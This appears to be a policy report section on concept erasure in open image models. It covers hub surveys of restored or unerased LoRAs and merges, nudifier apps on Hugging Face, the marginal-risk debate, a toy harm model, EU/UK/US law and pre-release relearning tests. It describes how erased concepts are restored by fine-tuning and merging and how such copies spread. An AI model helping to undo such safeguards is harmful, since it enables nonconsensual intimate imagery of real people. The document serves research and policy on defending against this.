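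The widest survey, by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, covers eight hubs up to May 2026. They searched with 99 keywords drawn from the hubs' own rules, had a language model classify the results, and found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one hub restricts. The count doesn't estimate how much of the hubs' content is harmful, because the search targeted such content. The definition is also broad, and 38% of the models infringe intellectual property, for instance by copying fictional characters. Each version of a model and each copy on another hub counts separately.

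### How one person's training reaches many users

If someone spends a few minutes restoring an object to an erased model and uploads the result, nobody else has to find pictures, choose settings or own a suitable graphics card. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai averaged 433 downloads each, so a 15-minute training run amounts to about two seconds of training per download. Downloads varied widely between models, and the 100 most popular had almost a tenth of all the downloads.

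People who can't train a model can pay someone who can. In the offers Ghosh and colleagues studied, the average payment was about $6 for explicit content and $5.30 for other content, although these averages include offers for single pictures. A LoRA is better value than a picture because anyone who has the file can keep using it to generate the same subject. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 models whose pages mostly led to the same order form and to a list of 914 completed commissions.

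One commercial service ran 3,928 of the models in Wang and colleagues' survey on its own servers, so customers could use them by sending a prompt, without downloading anything.

All of this would also apply to a file that restored an erased model's ability to generate golf balls. The file's creator might not even have to train on the erased model, if LoRAs made for the original model work on it.

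### Merged checkpoints without labels

A LoRA is a separate file, usually with a name that indicates its purpose, but a merged checkpoint may not show that it contains one. Suppose someone uses a LoRA to restore an erased model's ability to generate golf balls, adds the LoRA permanently to the model's weights, averages the result with a landscape model and uploads the merge as a tool for landscapes. The page need not mention golf balls, but anyone who downloads the model or uses it in another merge gets whatever golf-ball ability survived the averaging.

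Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that merging is common among full checkpoints. Their data include 1,141 of these, but the creators of 784 did not disclose how they made them. Of the remaining 357, 211 (59%) are merges, including 63 whose creators said they had merged in LoRAs. The true number of merges could therefore be anywhere from 211 to 995.

Records of models' parentage are incomplete outside this group too. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models of every kind on Hugging Face. FLUX.1-dev had more direct descendants than any other model. But the trees depend on creators naming the parent models, and a third of the models had no descriptive page. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of how traits pass from parent to child, because a merge has several parents and does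 not fit a tree. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

The weights themselves can supply some of the missing information. The method in *modelDNA* takes a small sample of weights from each model as a fingerprint. A merge is a weighted average of its parents, so its fingerprint $s_{\text{merged}}$ should be roughly the same average of theirs, and a program can look for the shares $k_i$ that make

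$$\Big\|\,s_{\text{merged}} - \sum_i k_i s_i\Big\|^2$$

as small as possible. The paper checked the recovered shares against merges whose creators had published the recipe. A hub could use this to find out that a landscape model is, say, one-third something else. It would need the other parent's fingerprint to do so, which it won't have if the parent never left somebody's computer.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) identify a LoRA's subject from its weights, with the aim of screening for child abuse material without generating any images. For each layer, they find the direction in which the LoRA's update $BA$ pushes the output most strongly (the leading left singular vector), then join these directions together and give them to a simple classifier. They tested the method on 957 harmless LoRAs in seven categories, such as faces, birds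 and textures. Given one LoRA from a category and one from outside it, the classifier ranked the one from the category higher 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same group surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on one large hub and found that only about a fifth came with a detailed record of their training, so such a method is clearly needed. Merged checkpoints would be harder to screen, because the hub would first have to subtract the right base model, and the updates from several parents would still be mixed together.

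### Photo-editing apps on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts apps, called Spaces, that let people run a model in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the image-editing apps that came first in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plainly worded request to undress them. Seven of the nine models complied. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* calls these the most popular apps, but Hugging Face ranked them by relevance, not use.

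Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 tasks and had a language model look for safeguards in the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

They also set up their own editing apps, which recorded requests for a week and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. The apps didn't record who made each request, so the share of users who made sexual requests is unknown. Because every request failed, some users probably reworded theirs and tried again. If people making sexual requests did this more often than others, the 73% figure would be too high.

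These were hosted applications. The results are not evidence of relearning, because Bouchaud and Semenzin didn't examine whether any of the seven models had ever lost the ability to produce such pictures. A model that nobody had tried to restrict would have behaved the same way.

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. Bouchaud and Semenzin told the company about their findings before publication and say they included some of its feedback in the report, which has no separate reply from the company. Two days after the study came out, a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company how it had reviewed such apps before making them public. A 5 August update to the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests apps for this ability.

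### What happened when the hubs changed their rules

Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. In April 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money from real people's likenesses and made models of real people harder to find.

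This did not satisfy the payment companies, and Civitai lost card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models of real people the same month, citing new laws and payment processors. Many users moved their models to a rival hub, Tensor.Art, but 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that it soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

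April 2025 was the busiest month in Wang and colleagues' data. A single archive site accounted for 62% of that month's new entries, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai's new rules. This looks more like bulk copying than the migration Wang and colleagues describe, because the archive gathers models from other sites, so a creator's work could appear there without the creator doing anything. Uploads of this kind of model to Civitai barely changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

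After the May ban, users organised to save the models of real people, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Wagner and Cetinic counted on Civitai in January. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, told Transformer for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and she encouraged people to report it. She didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for the models itself. Transformer later sent the company the models' addresses.

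When Wang and colleagues examined the archive site, Hugging Face was still storing files for it. They traced 3,820 files to 942 repositories, which belonged to 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, so a moderator who relied on descriptions or user reports could easily miss them. But because so few accounts were involved, a hub that looked for these files could remove many of them at once. Backups would limit the effect, as two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files.

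By then the archive was offering 997 models that Civitai had already removed. These made up 11.99% of the archive's 8,318 entries in Wang and colleagues' survey, and 4% of all the models they found. A survey of public sites can't establish what share of removed models survived, because it misses those that disappeared everywhere. It also misses files on users' own computers, and Wagner and Cetinic point out that a ban can't recall what people have already downloaded.

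The bans may still have affected casual users. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, and a model that survives only in an unlabelled repository is much harder to come across. None of the surveys measured whether people used such models less after the bans.

In April 2026 Civitai split its service in two. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* describes a safe-for-work site at the old address and a separate one for mature content, again largely because of payment companies. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's advertisement, adds that the second site accepts only cryptocurrency. Separating content depends on correct labels. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) took 1,000 LoRAs at random from an earlier safe-for-work version of Civitai and still ran the sample pictures through a classifier in case some were explicit.

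### Which models the adapters were made for

Wang and colleagues' survey included 22,135 models with a stated base. Of these, 57% were based on two community-made families derived from SDXL, and another 22% on Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x. On the hub that Africa and colleagues studied, 69% of the LoRAs were for Flux, 18% for SDXL and its relatives, and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs don't report using concept erasure, so the base models usually had no erasure for the adapters to undo.

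Often there was no lost concept to restore. Wei and colleagues found that 37% of the explicit images on Civitai came from models that weren't made for such content, because a prompt was enough to produce it. In other cases the adapter added something new to the model. Stable Diffusion probably couldn't generate the face of someone with fewer than 10,000 followers, so a LoRA of that person, however harmful, is ordinary personalisation rather than relearning.

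The surveys count the few adapters relevant to removed content within larger groups. Wang and colleagues group Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose training data Stability AI had filtered, with 1.x. Africa and colleagues put all versions of Flux together, so the 69% of LoRAs in that group includes any for FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs trained to suppress certain content, as well as those for FLUX.1. They also combine Stable Diffusion 2.x with 3.x, and that group makes up 2% of the LoRAs. The share may be small because filtering made those models hard to adapt, or because few people liked them enough to try.

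## Whether releasing erased image models openly is worthwhile

Whether to release an erased model depends partly on the alternative, so surveys of sharing sites can't settle the question alone. Releasing an erased model usually compares well with publishing the same model unerased, but less well with keeping the weights private and letting people use the model through a website.

### Reasons to erase before publishing

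Few people train models. Hawkins and colleagues report 2,804 uploaders and 14.9 million downloads for "Celebrity" models on Civitai. Even if every downloader took 50 files, that is roughly 100 downloaders for each uploader. The model's behavior when downloaded is therefore what matters for most users.

An erased model also protects people who never wanted the content, such as a teacher making pictures for a class. Others might ask for it on a whim but wouldn't collect pictures and install training software to get it. Black Forest Labs relies on this argument when it says its safeguards raise the expertise, data and computing needed to misuse FLUX.2.

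Suriyakumar and colleagues, whose experiments did much to show how easily erasure is reversed, still call it a valuable tool for developers. They point out that a developer can't always list every unwanted concept before the first training run. If a painter objects to a model two months after its release, the developer can publish a version with the painter's style erased within a day. Filtering the data and retraining would take tens of thousands of GPU-hours or more.

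A developer that has erased a concept and tested the result can also show this work to a regulator or a court as evidence of diligence. But there are limits to what it can promise. Suriyakumar and colleagues couldn't erase more than one fictional character from a model without badly damaging the characters they wanted to keep, so a film studio that wanted its whole cast removed might have to accept a much worse model or a partial erasure.

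### Reasons not to rely on it

The Civitai figures can support the opposite conclusion. If 2,804 people can supply millions of downloads, it matters much less that most users can't train a model, because somebody else will train one for them.

Hosted services spread a single copy of a model even further. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined the ten most-visited websites that offer to undress people in photographs. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026, and at least two sent the photographs to what they labelled an open-weight model. The report does not suggest that anyone had to undo an erasure first, so it is evidence of how many people one copy can reach, not of relearning.

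Developers also can't recall a model once it is public. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that sites stop distributing, where feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were still common base models in Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey. People who want the removed content have no reason to switch to an erased version.

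Describing a concept as "erased" can itself cause harm. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and warns that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what a model does. Most methods tested on image models look much more like suppression. A company that reads "golf balls erased" on a model's page may assume the information has been removed and drop an output filter it would otherwise have kept.

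This mistake is more likely to matter because the company's own harmless fine-tuning may restore the model's ability to generate golf balls without the company noticing. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that in many settings it would be unacceptable for an erased concept to reappear even rarely.

### Filtering the data or keeping the weights private

A developer who accepts these objections can still publish an open model by filtering its training data. The best evidence for this option comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models, but those models could still use the filtered information when a prompt supplied it. An image-editing model has the same weakness when a user uploads a photograph that contains what the filter removed.

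Filtering the training data requires the developer to choose which concepts to exclude before training starts, and a strict filter can remove a lot of harmless material, as Stable Diffusion 2.0's did. Filtering therefore suits a few categories that the developer already knows it will never want, but it works poorly for a painter who objects after the model is released.

A developer that hosts a model instead of releasing the weights can check prompts and finished pictures, suspend accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. Customers lose some privacy because their pictures pass through someone else's computers. Outside researchers also cannot examine the weights, which is how they discovered most of what is known about failed erasures.

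Hosting helps only if the host wants to prevent misuse. The websites Mantzarlis examined are also hosted, and when Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten of them with an AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content. The law firm Paul Weiss' briefing *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the European Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised AI images, such as those made with Grok, the social network X's image tool, which was under its owner's control throughout.

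### The extra risk from one more open model

*Marginal risk is* the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses this idea to examine earlier studies of the dangers of open models, including a 2023 study by Lakatos of intimate pictures made without consent. It checks whether each study identifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that existed without open models, shows what risk open models add, and considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against.

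Lakatos identified the threat clearly, showed that sites distributing such pictures had tens of millions of visitors, and linked open models to the growth of services that make the pictures. But the study didn't describe the risk from older tools such as face-swapping software, examine existing defences, or compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop. The assessment therefore rates the study's evidence of marginal risk as partial.

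The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also considered marginal risk in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government keep monitoring open-weight models. The report concerned large general-purpose models, so it does not directly address erased image generators.

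For image models, the evidence that unerased rivals exist has become stronger since then, notably from AI Forensics' tests on Hugging Face, which Stan (2026) also reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. If those rivals are as good as a new model, publishing the new one adds little to what people can do deliberately, and erasing concepts from it prevents little deliberate misuse.

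Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it can understate what developers could achieve by acting together. If ten companies publish equally good models, each can truthfully say that erasing a concept from its own model would change almost nothing, because the other nine would still be available. But if all ten erased the same concept, anyone who wanted it would need a restored copy or an older model.

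### A simple model of the harm prevented

A small calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. Every number in this part is invented. Let $u$ be the share of harm that an unerased model would cause through people who use it exactly as released, and let $d$ be the share of the remaining harm that doesn't happen because retraining is too much trouble. If the erasure works until someone changes the model, the share of harm it prevents is

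$$P = u + (1-u)\,d$$

If half the harm would come from unmodified use ($u = 0.5$) and deterrence prevents 40% of the rest ($d = 0.4$), erasure prevents 70% of the harm. Out of 1,000 harmful pictures, it would prevent the 500 from unmodified use and 200 of the other 500.

This assumes that everyone who wants the concept back has to retrain the model personally. To allow for ready-made copies, split $u$ into the harm nobody intended, $a$, and the harm caused by people who want the content but would never train a model, $b$. Let $q$ be the share of $b$ that returns because those people find another way to get the content. Then

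$$P = a + b(1-q) + (1-a-b)\,d$$

The table applies this to three kinds of harm: mixed ($a = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$), mostly accidental ($a = 0.7$, $b = 0.2$) and mostly deliberate ($a = 0.02$, $b = 0.28$). Each figure in the table is the percentage of harm that erasure prevents, compared with releasing the same model unerased.

| Situation | $q$ | $d$ | Mixed | Mostly accidental | Mostly deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
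| Everyone must retrain for themselves | 0 | 0.40 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| A restored copy exists but is hard to find | 0.30 | 0.20 | 51.0 | 86.0 | 35.6 |
| A restored copy is one download away | 0.80 | 0.05 | 28.5 | 74.5 | 11.1 |
| An equally good unerased rival exists | 0.95 | 0 | 21.5 | 71.0 | 3.4 |

Once a restored copy of the model is easy to download, most of the remaining benefit of erasure in the mixed case comes from preventing accidental outputs. Erasure can still be very useful for keeping unexpected pictures out of a classroom tool, but it loses most of its effect when the aim is to stop people from deliberately imitating a particular painter.

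How soon a restored copy appears also matters. If the harm would be spread evenly over two years and an easy download appears after one month, erasure prevents about 30% of the mixed harm over the two years. If the download appears after a year, erasure prevents about 49%. A method that only delays relearning is therefore still useful. But the delay depends on the most capable uploader, who may be much faster than an ordinary user.

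Clumsy erasure can undo some of its benefit by making the model worse. If this drives a quarter of ordinary users to an unerased rival, the erasure prevents 150 accidents in the mixed case instead of 200.

The result can be very different if the alternative is to publish nothing. If there are no rival models, withholding the mixed-case model prevents all 1,000 harmful pictures, while releasing the erased version still allows 300 if everyone must retrain it, or 715 if people can download a restored copy. If there is an equally good unerased rival, releasing the erased model leaves 785 harmful pictures. Withholding it leaves the same 785, because the people who make them use the rival, and may also leave up to 200 accidental ones if people who would have chosen the erased model use the rival too. Publishing an erased model can therefore reduce harm when unerased models are already available,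 provided the new model isn't much better than they are at making the unwanted pictures.

The calculation leaves out the benefits of open release, such as private use and independent research. It also treats all harmful pictures as equally bad. For the worst categories, a developer might reasonably refuse to release the model even if the expected number of extra pictures were small.

### What the EU ban asks of people who publish models

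Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make sexual or intimate pictures of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. This is the law that comes closest to addressing whether erasure is enough for image models, though it doesn't apply to erased concepts such as golf balls or Van Gogh's style.

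The amended text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits a provider from releasing a system in two situations. In one, making the banned material is the system's intended purpose. In the other, both of these conditions must hold:

- the system's design, training or abilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification
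- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Erasure could therefore help a provider either by counting as a safeguard or by preventing the system from producing the material unless somebody modifies it significantly.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but not concept erasure. The list is illustrative, so a developer could argue that erasure belongs on it, perhaps because it is similar to refusal training. But being on the list doesn't make a measure sufficient. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it in the specific case. They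 must also account for foreseeable ways around them that don't need significant technical modification.

Much then depends on what counts as "significant", which the amended articles don't define. Retraining every weight in a model probably counts. Loading a ready-made LoRA into a popular program takes a few clicks, which would be hard to call significant on the user's part, although someone else may have done substantial technical work to make the file. A user who fine-tunes on harmless pictures also modifies the model, but without intending to get around anything.

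It is also unclear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only weights. It applies to AI *systems*, and under the AI Act's original preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) argues that someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for the banned purpose may be covered, but that distributing weights isn't obviously covered in the same way. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that the rules also cover misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they didn't consider the point settled.

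The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but according to Osborne Clarke's text, the exemption doesn't cover systems that fall under the Act's prohibitions. When someone gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released. The provider of a hosted service can change the model for everyone overnight, while the publisher of open weights can release a corrected version and ask hubs to remove the old one.

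Commission guidelines could resolve some of these questions, and a draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027. For now, the law neither makes erasure sufficient nor rules it out. Paul Weiss advises makers of image models to review several kinds of safeguard, including data filtering and checks on prompts and outputs, but doesn't list erasure.

### British and American rules

British and American rules give developers less direction on how to build or edit a model. Shultz and colleagues report that newly enacted rules in both countries require AI-generated intimate pictures to be removed within 48 hours. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 applies this requirement to platforms that host users' content and makes it a crime to publish such pictures. A removal deadline helps victims after a picture appears, but it doesn't require the model's maker to erase anything from the model. Erasure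 also wouldn't excuse a platform that missed the deadline.

In 2025 the British government put to Parliament a measure that acts at an earlier stage, targeting image generators made or adapted to produce child abuse images. It applies based on the tool's purpose, so the earlier erasure does not protect someone who adapts an erased model for that purpose. None of these measures makes concept erasure a sufficient safeguard for a model's publisher.

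### Responsibility after someone else fine-tunes the model

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who should be responsible for the harm if fine-tuning removes a published model's safeguards. The developer might have a duty to remove the concept permanently, or the person whose fine-tuning brought it back might be responsible, even if they did so by accident.

Under EU law's definitions, a company that fine-tunes an image model and sells it inside an app is the provider of that app's AI system, and the ban applies to what the company releases. Innocent users have more protection because the ban on use applies only to people who use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Regulation 2026/1744 states that this doesn't cover accidental generation.

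It is less clear whether the ban covers private individuals. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using a system for personal, non-professional activity, although Alexandersson writes that private individuals are now forbidden to use AI for this purpose too. They may still break national criminal law. Supplying a model "on the market" must also be part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A company that gives away weights to attract customers would probably qualify, but a hobbyist who uploads a restored copy might not. So the person who does most to spread the restored concept could be one of the hardest to reach under this part of the AI Act.

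The AI Act also imposes documentation and transparency duties on providers of general-purpose models, but these rarely pass to a fine-tuner. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines because the AI Act itself doesn't settle when a modifier becomes a provider, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

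A compute threshold is almost irrelevant to relearning. A third of the compute used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 is about 50,000 GPU-hours, roughly 700,000 times as much as one of Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth restorations took, ignoring differences between the GPUs. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) similarly warns, from its writers' experience in legal practice, that fine-tuning on modest data can quickly change open models' capabilities while using a small fraction of the threshold compute.

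Some older image models may fall outside these duties. The guidelines cover text-to-image models trained with more than $10^{23}$ calculations, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on A100 cards running at 40% of their top speed, it took about $7 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, slightly below the threshold. The ban on intimate and abusive material doesn't depend on this threshold.

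AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, argued before the ban passed that the AI Act should hold both providers and deployers accountable, since national laws on sexualised digital violence vary widely. The relearning experiments support a similar split of responsibility. A developer can test once how well its erasure survives common kinds of training, which is far less work than having thousands of users repeat the test. But only the person who fine-tunes a model can see the pictures and captions they have chosen and test the result before passing it on. Someone who deliberately restores a harmful concept should bear the main blame for that, but this doesn't excuse a developer whose erasure fails after an afternoon of ordinary training.

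### Testing a model before release

People who disagree about open release can still agree that a developer should fine-tune an erased model before publishing it and check whether the concept returns. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, although other laws still apply. For a model with golf balls erased, a reasonable set of tests would include:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA training on related harmless pictures, such as tennis balls and golf clubs
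- the same training with the text encoder included
- training on a few real pictures of golf balls, to measure how long deliberate relearning takes
- merges with ordinary fine-tuned models, which cost almost nothing to make.

The same erasure method can work on golf balls but fail on a painter's style or a sensitive category. Developers therefore need to test the specific concepts they say they have removed, under legal arrangements suited to that content.

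They should also be careful with a result of zero. If a model draws no golf balls in 500 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 60 golf balls in 10,000 pictures. A larger test lowers this limit, and so does a more varied set of prompts, though that effect is harder to measure.

The model's page can then give the test results instead of the word "erased". To use invented figures, a developer might report that the original model drew a golf ball in 96% of 500 test pictures, the erased model in none, and the erased model in 12% after full fine-tuning on 500 pictures of other sports equipment. The page should name the erasure method, the prompts, the length of training and the detector. It should also list what the developer didn't test, including merges if nobody tried them, so that users who plan to merge the model know.

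Anyone who fine-tunes the model should repeat the basic tests before sharing or selling the new version. A company that runs the model for customers also has good reason to keep an output filter, which can still catch images of golf balls if the company's own training has brought the concept back.
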